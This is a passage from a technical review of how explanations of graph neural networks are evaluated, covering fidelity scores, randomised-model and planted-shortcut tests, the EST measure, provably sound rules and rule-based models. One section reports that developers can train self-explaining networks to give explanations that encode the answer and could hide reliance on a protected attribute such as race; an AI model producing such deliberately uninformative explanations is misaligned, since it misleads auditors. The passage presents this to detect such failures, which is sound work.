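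F-Fidelity's published experiments cover images, time series and text but not graphs, so its advantage for GNNs has not been shown. It also scores the copy instead of the original model. With a larger β, the copy handled missing parts better but agreed less often with the original. In one time-series experiment, the copy's accuracy on complete inputs was four percentage points higher than the original's, so at least 4% of the predictions must have changed.

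### What to report

Recent benchmarks don't settle which measure to use. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) provides a software library for comparing explainers and proposes two new measures, Pertinence and Effective Compactness. It finds that both are clearly related to existing fidelity scores. It includes only explainers that score both features and edges, so it does not cover rules or prose. By design, its measures test whether an explanation is consistent with the model, not with real-world facts.

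Until there is a standard, a fidelity score needs enough detail beside it for a reader to work out what it means:

| Item | For a rule | For a subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Class balance | the share of positives in the test, with precision and recall for each class | separate scores for each predicted class |
| Uncovered cases | the shares of nodes that satisfy no rule and several rules | the share of cases with an empty explanation |
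| Size | the number of clauses and conditions | the number of nodes and edges, and their share of the neighbourhood |
| Random baseline | rules written for randomly chosen exemplars | random subgraphs of the same size |
| Trivial baseline | rules that are always true and always false | the target node alone, and the whole neighbourhood |
| Test method | how the score treats ambiguous cases | the formula, the output measured and the meaning of removal |

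Precision should be reported at the classes' natural proportions as well as on a balanced test set, since users will apply the rules to the full graph. For subgraph explanations, scores at several sizes are more informative than a score at one size. *F-Fidelity* proves that, under idealised conditions, its version of Fid+ rises as the explanation grows to include all the most important elements, and eventually falls as less important ones dilute the explanation. In tests on images of digits, the shape of the curve of Fid+ against explanation size indicated roughly how much of the image the digit filled.

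Scores can also vary between repeated runs because the GNN was retrained, the explainer was rerun or the language model gave another answer, and one overall error bar doesn't separate these sources. Di Mauro and colleagues trained each GNN from ten random starting points at each of four depths. They based their error bars on the ten starting points because graphs scored with the same network aren't independent trials. For one combination of GNN and dataset, the effect was positive with two layers and negative with three, four or five, but the average hid this. Rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph and network often produced only weakly related rankings, and training it for as many as 1,600 steps didn't reliably fix this.

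## Testing whether the explanation depends on the model

An explanation can be stable across runs, match the network's predictions well and still have little to do with how the network works. In the GSPELL paper, Baghershahi and colleagues object that a language model shown only inputs and predictions can't distinguish between two networks with the same outputs. They call it "theoretically wrong" to ask for such an explanation. The language model can still write a convincing explanation from the class name.

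### What agreement can rule out

Suppose two networks sort papers into "Theory" and "other". The first uses the words in the abstract and is always right. The second uses only a marker, such as a formatting code, that occurs in 95% of theory papers and 5% of other papers. The two networks agree on 95% of papers. A rule that lists theory vocabulary could therefore have a fidelity of 100% for the first network and 95% for the second, although it is wrong about how the second one works.

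Testing more papers of the same kind doesn't help, because the second figure stays at 95%. Even if a rule matches a network on all of 400 independent new papers, this shows only that the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%, for papers like those in the test.

Altering the inputs distinguishes the two networks, because adding or removing the marker changes all of the second network's predictions and none of the first's. The alteration has to be realistic, since a GNN's output on graphs unlike its training data can be misleading, as *GInX-Eval* found for cut graphs. It is realistic here because the data contains both theory papers without the marker and other papers with it.

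Different networks can give the same output for every possible input. The toy network averages a paper's own count with its neighbours' mean and compares the result with 3. Another network could add the two numbers and compare the sum with 6. No test of outputs can distinguish these networks, but any statement about which input changes would change the class is true of both if it is true of one. The argument in the GSPELL paper is therefore strongest against explanations that describe a network's internal steps, and against language models that see only a fixed sample of cases. It is weaker against a rule about inputs and outputs that has been tested on well-chosen changes to the input.

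GSPELL's solution, giving the language model the GNN's embeddings, doesn't fully answer the argument either. Two networks could reach the same embeddings by different steps, and the language model may ignore the embeddings. Baghershahi and colleagues warn that with too few soft tokens, the language model relies on its prior knowledge of such texts. But with one token per node, their fidelity was 92.0% on Amazon and 86.2% on Cora, almost the same as the 91.1% and 86.5% with five. Either one token carries enough information, or the tokens have little effect.

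### Replacing the trained model with a random one

A direct test is to give the explainer a different model and see whether the text changes. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that predicts how well a substance dissolves. The model is a set of boosted decision trees, small trees whose outputs add up to the prediction, rather than a GNN. A language model first describes the molecules, then interprets the SHAP value of each feature. It receives the prediction and the paths taken through the trees only after these two steps. It then writes an explanation, checks it against the evidence and shortens it.

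The test used the same prompts for the trained model and a randomised copy. Another language model compared the two explanations in 30 cases and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The overall average was 1.83, with averages of 1.37 for the conclusions, 1.53 for the reasoning, 1.90 for the causes and 2.53 for the points covered. Ramani and colleagues conclude that the text is "strictly faithful" to the evidence.

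The result shows that the language model didn't write the same explanation every time, but it doesn't justify calling the explanations "strictly faithful". Randomising the predictive model also changes its predictions, so a language model that ignored the SHAP values and simply justified the predicted solubility would still write different explanations for "dissolves well" and "barely dissolves". A language model that got the sign of every SHAP value wrong would pass the test too, because its text would still change with the values. The paper also gives no agreement score for two explanations of the same trained model, so it is unclear how much of the difference is ordinary variation in the language model's writing.

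A fuller version of the test would make four comparisons:

| Explanations compared | What high agreement would mean |
|---|---|
| Two runs on the same trained model | the language model writes consistently |
| Trained model and random model | the text depends little on the model |
| Same prediction, with evidence from the trained model and from the random one | the text follows the prediction and ignores the evidence |
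| Full prompt and class name alone | the evidence adds little to the class name |

For a GNN, the random copy has the same layers with new random weights. It still averages over neighbours, so its explanations may legitimately resemble the trained model's to some degree. The test is most useful for prose that no program checks, such as GSPELL's sentences and the rules in *GRAFT*, but neither paper reports this test.

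Expert ratings can't replace this test. In the *DISSOLVR* study, 22 chemists rated the explanations at 3.75 out of 5 on average. When the same chemists guessed the solubility range themselves, they were right 17.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People who can't predict the outcome will have trouble noticing that an explanation of it is wrong. Having the chemists also rate the random model's explanations would have shown whether they could tell the difference.

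### Planting a shortcut

Another test uses a network whose predictions can be partly explained in advance. The tester adds a feature correlated with one class, retrains the network so that it learns to use this shortcut, and checks whether the explanation mentions the feature. *GRAFT* does this for GNNs. Its method follows the four stages described earlier: it picks ten exemplars of a class, estimates how much each feature contributes to the GNN's score for that class, averages the absolute values of these contributions over the exemplars, and has a language model write a rule from the top 15 features.

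The contributions come from a method called integrated gradients. For feature i of a node with features x, the contribution to the class score f is:

IGᵢ = xᵢ × (average slope of f with respect to feature i as x rises from zero to its real value)

In the toy network, paper B uses the word "neural" twice and its neighbours use it five times on average. The slope of B's value with respect to its own count is always ½, so B's own use of the word contributes 2 × ½ = 1. If B did not use the word, its value would drop by the same amount, from 3.5 to 2.5. The neighbours contribute the other 2.5, which the published formula leaves out because it varies only the exemplar's own features.

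To plant the shortcut, the developers added a yes-or-no feature that was present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the rest. They then trained a new GNN and ran the method on it, once for each of 11 combinations of a dataset and a GNN. The planted feature ranked among the top three for its class in all 11 and first in nine. It came second on Actor, a network of film actors, and third on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, both with the GCN type of network. On Cora, it stayed in the top 20 even when the developers weakened its link to the class by raising the share of nodes with the wrong value from 5% to 40%.

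This is a good result for the feature list, but it doesn't show whether the list depends on the GNN. A program that lists the most common features of each class without using the GNN would also find a feature that 95% of the class has. The paper acknowledges this and argues that the gradients confirm that the GNN uses the feature. This is reasonable, because a feature that the GNN doesn't use has a gradient of zero. But the paper doesn't check this independently, for example by switching the feature on and off and counting how many predictions change.

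A separate comparison gives some evidence that the lists depend on the GNN. The table shows how much of the GNN's accuracy remained when it could use only 20 features per class:

| Dataset | *GRAFT*'s features | Most common features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.153 |
| PubMed | 0.806 | 0.683 | 0.344 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.068 |
| Computers | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.124 |
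| Squirrel | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.202 |

The gradients clearly helped on PubMed and Computers, made little difference on Cora, and did slightly worse than simple counting on Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network of computer scientists.

Dropping the signs also makes a feature that counts against a class look the same as one that supports it. The planted feature reached the top 20 for classes other than its own, including four of the other six on Cora. If a node in "Neural Networks" happens to have the marker for "Theory", the marker probably lowers the node's score for its own class, but the language model could describe it as supporting that class. The formula also gives zero to any feature that a node lacks, so the list can't support a rule in which a class depends on the absence of a word.

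### The sentence was not part of the test

*GRAFT*'s automatic scores, including those for the planted feature, evaluate the list, not the sentence that a user reads. The language model could leave the shortcut out of that sentence. Its prompt contains the class name and asks for the "key themes" of the papers in the class, so the language model may treat a strange word at the top of the list as noise, even though someone auditing the GNN needs to see that word.

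Testing the sentence would take a few more steps:

1. Give the planted feature an ordinary name that has nothing to do with the class.
2. Retrain the GNN, then switch the feature on and off in test nodes to measure how much the GNN relies on it.
3. Generate the explanation several times and have a program search each version for the name.
4. Repeat this with a GNN that cannot use the feature, leaving the feature in the data. The name should now be absent, or appear only as something the GNN ignores.

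The last step catches an explainer that describes the data instead of the GNN. Comparing explanations of different GNNs would also catch this. On Cora, only 29% of the top 20 features appeared in the lists for at least three of the four kinds of GNN tested, so the explanations should differ too. If the four sentences for a class, one for each kind of GNN, still read alike, the explainer probably based them on the class name.

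Only human ratings assess the sentences themselves, and they raise the same concern. Volunteers rated 34 rules from 1 to 5. Average accuracy ranged from 4.38 to 4.79 across five datasets, but "accuracy" meant how well a rule described the class, not the GNN. The volunteers saw the class name and the top five features. They had no rules generated from shuffled features for comparison, which the paper lists as a limitation.

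Rules for two Amazon product datasets, Photo and Computers, received the highest accuracy scores, 4.79 and 4.59. According to the main text, the features in these datasets are named only by number. If so, the language model could have learned little about the products from the list of features, and must have written the rules mostly from the class names. But the appendix also describes these datasets as having interpretable features, so it isn't certain what the language model received.

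Two raters agreed about as often as they would by chance, and agreement measures that correct for chance were close to zero. The paper reports that two raters were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time and presents this as evidence of consistent judgement. However, 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, so two people rating independently at those rates would both choose 4 or 5, and therefore be within one point, in 0.93², or 86%, of cases.

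### Comparing a rule with "same class as the neighbours"

GnnXemplar's rules have a different problem, because they use the GNN's own predictions as inputs. For example, the rule for Rule Learning papers accepts a paper without any keywords if the GNN puts enough of the surrounding papers in that class. In BA-Shapes, the artificial graph with houses, the nodes have no features, so the rules can use little except the predicted classes of nearby nodes.

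The toy network shows how uninformative this can be. It puts papers A, B and C in "machine learning" and D and E in "other". Consider this rule:

machine learning IF more than half of the direct neighbours are in "machine learning"

The explanation is right on all five papers without referring to any words. It would also be right on all five if the network put every paper in "machine learning", or every paper in "other". A perfect score on this graph is therefore almost no evidence of what the network relies on.

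Real citation graphs make such rules easy to satisfy. According to *GRAFT*, 81% of the links in Cora join papers of the same class, and 74% of those in Citeseer do. Suppose that the GNN's predictions follow the same pattern, that the classes are equally common and that half the test nodes are in the class. A rule that copies the class of one random neighbour would accept 81% of the papers in a Cora class. It would wrongly accept about 3% of the others, since the remaining 19% of links are spread over six classes. Its fidelity would be:

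0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.89

GnnXemplar scored 0.83 on its version of Cora. The same estimate for Citeseer is 0.84, well below GnnXemplar's 0.92. These rough estimates come from the true labels, and a real test could give different figures. Still, they show that the comparison could change how impressive the published scores look.

Two baselines would settle this. One would use only the neighbours' predicted classes, with the best threshold from the training nodes. If it scored as well as GnnXemplar's full rules, the keywords and other features would add little to fidelity. The other would rewrite the rules without access to those classes. If it scored as well as the full rules, the neighbours' classes would be unnecessary. The experiments by Armgaan and colleagues include neither baseline, and nobody appears to have published either since.

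### A rule that contradicted the data

The strongest evidence that GnnXemplar's rules describe the GNN comes from Questions, a network of users on a question-and-answer site. Most neighbours of inactive users are active, but the rule for inactive users required at least half of a user's neighbours to be inactive. An explainer that described the data or relied on common sense about the site would have been unlikely to produce this rule. The rule matched the GNN's predictions, because the GNN had labelled many active neighbours as inactive. Only 68% of the users the GNN labelled inactive were actually inactive.

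This case serves the same purpose as a planted shortcut, although it arose by accident. The GNN had learned a pattern that was not in the data, and the rule showed this. The case also shows why rules sometimes need the GNN's predictions as inputs, since using the neighbours' true classes would have hidden the mistake.

The language model was only partly responsible for finding the pattern. Its prompt listed the share of each user's neighbours that the GNN classified as inactive, so a program could have found the pattern by averaging those shares. The pattern also doesn't prove that the GNN relied on the neighbours. The GNN could have classified a user and the neighbours as inactive because they all had similar features. Armgaan and colleagues checked the rule by plotting neighbourhoods, not by changing them. A direct test would be to replace the neighbours' features with those of clearly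 active users and count how many predictions changed.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

Researchers have doubted for some time that self-explaining GNNs guarantee faithful explanations. These networks have an extractor, which picks a small subgraph, and a classifier, which predicts the class from that subgraph. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations in both the networks and the measures used to judge them. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

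Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe a more complete failure. In their example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node that are the same in every graph. A graph is in class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor can count the colours itself, then pick the violet node for class 1 and the green node for class 0. The classifier only has to learn which node stands for which class. The network is always right, but the node it gives as an explanation is irrelevant to the task.

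Five published designs can provably reach the lowest possible error in this way. A developer can also cause it on purpose, by adding a training penalty that pushes the extractor towards chosen nodes. On four datasets and three kinds of network, the penalty lowered accuracy by at most two points. In a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, for example, the explanation could be a comma or a full stop. A dishonest developer could use the same method to hide a network's use of a protected attribute such as race.

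The researchers then checked how often existing measures reject these planted explanations. For each measure, they made 50 attempts per graph to find an alteration that exposes the explanation. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over the three kinds of network.

| Alteration | Colours | Digit images | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
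| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Remove other edges at random (robust Fid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest for part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| New measure (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The new measure is the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST. It keeps the explanation R and tries many ways of removing parts of the rest of the graph G:

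EST(R, G) = largest change in the prediction over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie within G

In a graph with three red nodes, two blue ones, and the green and violet nodes, the network predicts class 0 and gives the green node as its explanation. Removing edges doesn't change the prediction, because the network only counts colours. Keeping only the green node doesn't change it either, because with no red or blue nodes left, blue still doesn't outnumber red. But EST can also remove just the red nodes. Blue then outnumbers red, so the prediction changes to class 1 and EST rejects the explanation.

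EST was the most consistent measure, although swapping did slightly better on MUTAG. With 50 attempts, EST failed to reject about half of the planted explanations in the colour graphs, and more attempts raised the rejection rate only to about 65%. It can also reject a good explanation if removing nodes produces a graph so unusual that the network's output means little. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to catch more bad explanations.

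Similar explanations appeared without any manipulation. One kind of network, SMGNN, classified 87% of digit images correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another, GSAT, highlighted the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. The researchers had tuned the networks to give small explanations, so these rates may not apply to ordinary settings. EST doesn't penalise large explanations. On the sentences, GSAT gave the whole graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none.

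### Applying the new measure to rules

This failure arises because the extractor and classifier learn together. A rule for an already trained GNN can't create such a code inside the GNN, because the GNN's weights no longer change. A language model that learns to write explanations could still learn to do something similar. GraphNarrator's training, for example, favours texts from which another language model can guess the predicted class. Before scoring a text, GraphNarrator's developers remove words that reveal the class, but the text can still hint at the class without describing how the GNN reached it.

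Azzolin and colleagues define EST only for subgraphs. It is easy to apply to GNNExplainer's subgraphs or the neighbours that GSPELL cites, by keeping those nodes, removing various others and rerunning the GNN. A Boolean rule doesn't pick out a subgraph, but a tester could adapt the idea by changing the input in ways that keep the rule true and checking whether the GNN still predicts the same class.

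The toy network shows how this would work on three rules that all have perfect fidelity:

| Rule for "machine learning" | Change that keeps the rule true for A | Network's class for A |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on a triangle of citations | set every count to 0 | other |
| More than half of neighbours are in the class | set A's count to 0 and B's to 3 | other |
| Own count ≥ 6, or own count ≥ 2 and neighbours' mean ≥ 4 | none can change the class | machine learning |

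In the second row, B and C stay in "machine learning" after the change, so the rule still accepts A, although A's own value falls to 2.25. Only the count rule survives. For a GnnXemplar rule, the program would have to keep the changes realistic and recalculate the neighbours' predicted classes after each one, since the rule depends on them. Failing to break a rule in 50 attempts would not prove that it can't be broken.

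## Deriving rules that provably hold for the model

For some GNNs, a program can prove that no graph will ever break a given rule. Logicians call such a rule sound. A rule for a class is sound for a network if, in every possible graph:

nodes that satisfy the rule ⊆ nodes that the network puts in the class

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. A sound rule therefore has 100% precision, measured against the network's predictions, on any graph, but it may miss nodes. A complete rule misses none, so its recall is 100%. A rule that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network.

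High fidelity doesn't imply soundness. Consider this rule for the toy citation network:

machine learning IF (own count ≥ 2) AND (some neighbour's count ≥ 4)

The rule matches the network on all five papers. But a new paper could use the word twice and have two neighbours, one that uses it four times and one that doesn't use it. The neighbours' mean is 2, so the paper's value is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 and the network puts it in "other", while the rule returns true. This one counterexample makes the rule unsound. A test set could easily lack such a paper, especially if papers mostly cite others on their own topic. The earlier count rule, which uses the neighbours' mean instead, is sound.

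### What logic can express about a GNN

Whether a network has an equivalent rule depends partly on the language of the rules. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which formulas of first-order logic a message-passing GNN can match on every node of every graph. One such formula is:

Red(x) AND there is a y such that (Edge(x, y) AND Blue(y))

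A GNN can compute the formula "the node is red and has a blue neighbour" in two layers by using one number for each part of the formula. The first layer adds up the blue neighbours and caps the total at 1, which gives 1 if there is any blue neighbour. The second layer adds this number to the number for "red", subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The result is 1 only if both numbers are 1.

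Barceló and colleagues prove that the first-order formulas a GNN can match are exactly those of graded modal logic. Formulas in this logic can describe a node's own features and state that it has at least N neighbours of some kind, with those neighbours described in the same way. They cannot describe nodes that can't be reached along edges. For example, no ordinary GNN can compute "there is an isolated node in the graph", because messages only travel along edges.

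GNNs can also compute things that this logic cannot express. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another. GnnXemplar's rules contain similar conditions, such as "more than 70% of direct neighbours", which are easy to express in Python. The theorem also concerns what some GNN could compute, so it doesn't show which formula, if any, a particular trained network has learned.

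### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Much of the work on sound rules concerns knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Paris is in France", and GNNs that predict the missing facts. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied a common network for this task, R-GCN, in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*. They used a version that adds up the messages from each node's neighbours. They chose simple rules and added all the facts that follow from them to the data, then checked whether the trained network had learned any sound rule that doesn't use NOT.

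For the R-GCNs that Morris and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, no rule without NOT held on every graph, even when a model's accuracy was 99.66%. The proof starts from any such rule and a graph that satisfies its conditions. If some kind of distant node lowers the score for the class, even slightly, adding enough of these nodes pushes the score below the threshold, and the model no longer predicts the class. The rule's conditions still hold, because adding facts can't make conditions without NOT false, so the enlarged graph is a counterexample. Morris and colleagues found such nodes for every class of every one of these models.

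The counterexample to a rule may need a node with far more neighbours than any in the data. A rule could therefore be unsound and still hold on every graph a user will meet. Morris and colleagues list a more relaxed definition of soundness as future work.

Setting all negative weights to zero during training removes the problem, because extra facts can then never lower a score in a network that adds. On the dataset with 99.66% accuracy, this left accuracy unchanged and made 98% of the planted rules sound. The cost was much higher when the data also followed rules with NOT. The table shows the results as more of the network's outputs were forced to be monotonic, meaning that extra facts can't lower them:

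| Outputs forced to be monotonic | Accuracy (%) | Planted rules without NOT that were sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 0 |
| More than 0% | 79.5 | 0 |
| More than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| More than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| All | 66.9 | 52 |

### Networks that average over neighbours

In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) apply the same restriction to networks that take a mean, as the toy network does. Every weight must be zero or positive, and the features must be yes-or-no facts. They set negative weights to zero after each training step to enforce the first condition. An existing network with negative weights would have to be retrained, so this is not a post hoc method in the usual sense.

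In such a network, an extra feature can't lower a node's score, but an extra neighbour can, because it may pull down the mean. This severely limits which rules can be sound. Suppose a sound rule requires at least three neighbours with feature A. If a node satisfies the rule and we add thousands of plain neighbours, which have no features and no other links, it still satisfies the rule, so the network must still predict the class. But the three original neighbours now contribute almost nothing to the mean, so the network must also predict the class when every neighbour is plain, which means the rule didn't need to require feature A.

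Morris and Horrocks prove that every sound rule built from AND, OR and "at least n neighbours such that" reduces in this way to one or more rules of the form:

class IF (the node has features A₁ to Aₖ) AND (it has at least one link of each type P₁ to Pⱼ)

These rules can require a neighbour to exist but not to have any particular feature. The limit comes partly from the rule language. In the toy network, the rule "own count ≥ 2 and neighbours' mean ≥ 4" is sound and depends on the neighbours, but the language can't express a mean. Morris and Horrocks also show that one of these networks can compute "at least half of the neighbours have feature U", which no first-order formula can express. Rules with percentages, like GnnXemplar's, may therefore suit such networks better, but the published check doesn't cover them.

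Checking a rule takes a single run of the network. A program builds the smallest graph that satisfies the rule, consisting of one node with the required features and a plain neighbour at the end of each required link. If the network predicts the class for that node, the rule is sound, because any other graph that satisfies the rule gives the node at least as high a score. If it predicts otherwise, the small graph is a counterexample to the rule.

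The same idea works on the toy network. For the rule "own count ≥ 6", the smallest case is a paper with a count of 6 and one neighbour with a count of 0. Its value is (6 + 0) / 2 = 3, which just meets the threshold, so the rule is sound. For "own count ≥ 4", the value is 2, which is below the threshold, so the rule is unsound, even though both papers it accepts in the original graph are in the network's class.

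### Results on seven datasets

Six of the datasets are knowledge graphs, four of them based on WordNet, a database of word meanings. LUBM contains artificial data about universities, and the network classifies its people, courses and publications. The figures are averages over five training runs. The last two columns are for the restricted networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary weights (%) | Accuracy, no negative weights (%) | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules with no conditions |
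|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 2 |
| WN-hier (planted rules) | 99.5 | 99.8 | 22.6 | 0 |
| WN-sym (planted rules) | 99.4 | 100 | 0.4 | 0 |
| WN-hier_nmhier (some planted rules with NOT) | 86.2 | 71.6 | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2 | 93.4 | 1 | 0 |

The restriction improved accuracy on five datasets, and by 18 points on NELLv1. It lowered accuracy on LUBM and on the data that included rules with NOT.

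The results for WN-sym show how little these rules can cover. Its planted rules all have the form "if x is related to y, then y is related to x". The restricted network was 100% accurate but had almost no sound rules. To predict links, the network treats each pair of entities as a node and the relations between them as its features. A sound rule can then only use relations that hold for the same pair in the same order, so it can't express symmetry. In earlier experiments by Morris and colleagues, every planted rule on WN-sym was sound for a restricted network that used sums instead of averages. Morris and Horrocks suggest using sums or maximums when provable soundness matters.

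### Rules with no conditions

On average, the restricted networks had 2 sound rules with no conditions on LUBM and 29 on FB237v1. Two examples from LUBM are "everything is a publication" and "everything is an undergraduate student". On FB237v1, one such rule is that the two entities in any pair the network evaluates are siblings. These rules are absurd as facts about the world, but they correctly describe the network, which gives these answers for every input. Some rules with conditions are just as strange, such as "if Y is the state where X is located, then Y is also X's film genre".

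Morris and Horrocks trace the rule about publications to the fact that publications in LUBM have no incoming links. If a publication also has no known features, the network receives only zeros for it and must predict "publication" from them to classify it correctly. Without negative weights, no additional input can lower the score, so the network predicts "publication" for professors and courses too. An ordinary network could learn to lower the "publication" score for professors. The ban on negative weights, which makes the proof possible, therefore seems to have helped cause the fault.

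This is hard to see from the accuracy of 91.5% on LUBM. Precision fell from 96.9% to 87.8% under the restriction, which suggests that the model makes too many positive predictions but doesn't identify the rules behind them.

No study seems to have tested whether a language model would propose a rule with no conditions, but it seems unlikely with the existing prompts. *GRAFT*'s prompt asks for what "characterises" the papers in a class and for its key themes, and a rule that is always true provides neither. A language model that knows the class name would more naturally write that a publication has an author. GnnXemplar's loop would also discourage an always-true function, because half of its example nodes come from outside the exemplar's group and the function would get all of them wrong.

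A natural-looking rule can be provably sound and still hide a fault in the network. If the network predicts "publication" for everything, "anything with an author is a publication" is sound, and so is any other rule that ends in "publication". To expose the fault, a checker has to remove conditions from the rule and test it again. Morris and Horrocks do the equivalent by starting with the shortest rules and leaving out any longer rule that a shorter one already covers.

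### The cost of a proof

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions. With 11 features and 4 link types, each rule can include or omit any of 15 conditions, so there are 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules to check. (The paper's formula multiplies the numbers of features and link types in the exponent, but its total matches adding them.) Checking them all was feasible for the WordNet datasets, but on FB237v1, which has 237 relations, Morris and Horrocks could only check rules with at most one condition.

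Finding one short sound rule is much easier than finding them all. A program can start with a rule containing every condition that holds for a particular node. If that rule is sound, the program tries removing each condition in turn and leaves it out if the rule stays sound. The removals take at most one soundness check per condition. The result depends on the order of removal, and other short rules may exist.

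Some predictions match no short sound rule. Morris and Horrocks therefore also construct a longer kind of rule, which describes everything within reach of the node. It includes an upper limit on the number of neighbours, which prevents extra ones from diluting the mean. They prove that such a rule exists for every positive prediction and is always sound, but on LUBM these rules averaged 25 conditions, and the one for a university department had 1,914. That rule describes the department's complete surroundings, and a reader would learn little else from it.

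The average number of conditions per rule fell to 11 when a program tried short rules first. Only about 22 of the 1,990 correct positive predictions then needed the long form, so those few rules must have had several hundred conditions each. Most of the other rules were easy to read. For example, one classifies anything that has granted someone an undergraduate degree as a university.

Other restricted networks allow stronger results. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, study a class of networks that predict a link by computing a score from two nodes' embeddings. For some networks in this class, including all that take a maximum over neighbours, they give a procedure for finding a finite set of rules equivalent to the network. They exclude several popular scoring functions, such as TransE, because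 these subtract one embedding from another.

A weaker guarantee is possible for single nodes. For each prediction of a simplified GNN, Cavalcante and Rocha compute a minimal set of features, from the node and the nodes around it, that is sufficient to preserve the prediction. They then fit decision trees to these sets to get rules for whole classes, but the fidelity of those rules is measured rather than proven.

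### Replacing the GNN with rules

SymGraph avoids the problem by making the rules the model. Geng and colleagues introduced it in February 2026 for graph classification. It has no message passing:

1. Like LogicXGNN, it gives each node a code for the shape of its neighbourhood.
2. It summarises the features in each group of interchangeable positions.
3. A decision tree for each shape sorts these summaries into types. A predicate is one shape with one type.
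4. It counts how many nodes in the graph satisfy each predicate.
5. A final classifier predicts the graph's class from the counts.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, determines how finely to divide each shape into types. The final classifier is either a single decision tree, which gives readable rules such as "at least two rings and no star", or a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. The single-tree version needs no separate fidelity test because its rules make the predictions.

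The table compares test accuracy (%) with that of GIN (an ordinary GNN) and LogiX-GIN (a GNN that produces its own logical rules). PROTEINS is a dataset of protein structures.

| Dataset | GIN | LogiX-GIN | SymGraph, one tree | SymGraph, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 68.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 83.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| NCI1 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 84.7 |
| BBBP | 87.7 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 89.5 |

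Geng and colleagues report that the forest leads LogiX-GIN by about six points on average. The single tree leads by only about one point, and it is less accurate than GIN on the last three datasets. The paper calls the forest a "gray-box" because it shows which predicates matter most but gives no single rule.

SymGraph also reportedly trains 10 to 100 times faster than other self-explaining models, using only an ordinary processor. On Mutagenicity, SymGraph took about 350 seconds and LogiX-GIN took about 7,260, or 21 times as long. The advantage was smaller over GIN, which took 1,310 seconds, and KerGNN, another self-explaining model, which took 1,080.

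The single-tree version's accuracy fell by 6.2 points on PROTEINS and 1.3 points on Mutagenicity when it recorded only whether each predicate occurred, as GraphTrail and LogicXGNN do, instead of counting occurrences.

### A language model that proposes and a checker that proves

A language model could suggest rules for a GNN, and a separate program could try to prove them. Engineers already verify hardware this way. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes conditions that a circuit should always satisfy. A checker tests each condition and returns any counterexample to the language model, which revises the condition. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), a language model writes hints in a restricted format and the verifier checks them before use, so a bad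 hint can waste time but can't make the verifier accept a false proof.

The checker is essential because many proposals fail. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), three language models wrote specifications for 303 functions, and the program VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%). An output can fail because the proof lacks a necessary step, even if the function is correct. The best results came from Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, so current models may do better.

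Searches of papers since mid-2025 found no such loop for a GNN, though one may exist. The closest work supplies parts of it. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) provides a different kind of checker. *Spec2Weights* (2026) works in the opposite direction, certifying networks that a language model writes from a specification.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) gives the strongest proof. Its system learned to compute whether one node can reach another within six edges, and the researchers proved that the formula extracted from it is correct on every finite graph of the kind they consider. They also tested returning counterexamples during training, to the network itself rather than to a language model. Successful runs rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 on one task and from 2 to 5 out of 10 on another, but with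 so few runs, chance could explain either difference.

For the restricted networks of Morris and Horrocks, the loop would be simple to build:

1. The language model proposes a rule in the form that the check accepts.
2. A program builds the smallest graph that satisfies the rule and runs the network on it.
3. If the rule fails, the language model receives that graph as a counterexample.
4. If the rule holds, the program removes any unnecessary conditions, all of them if possible.

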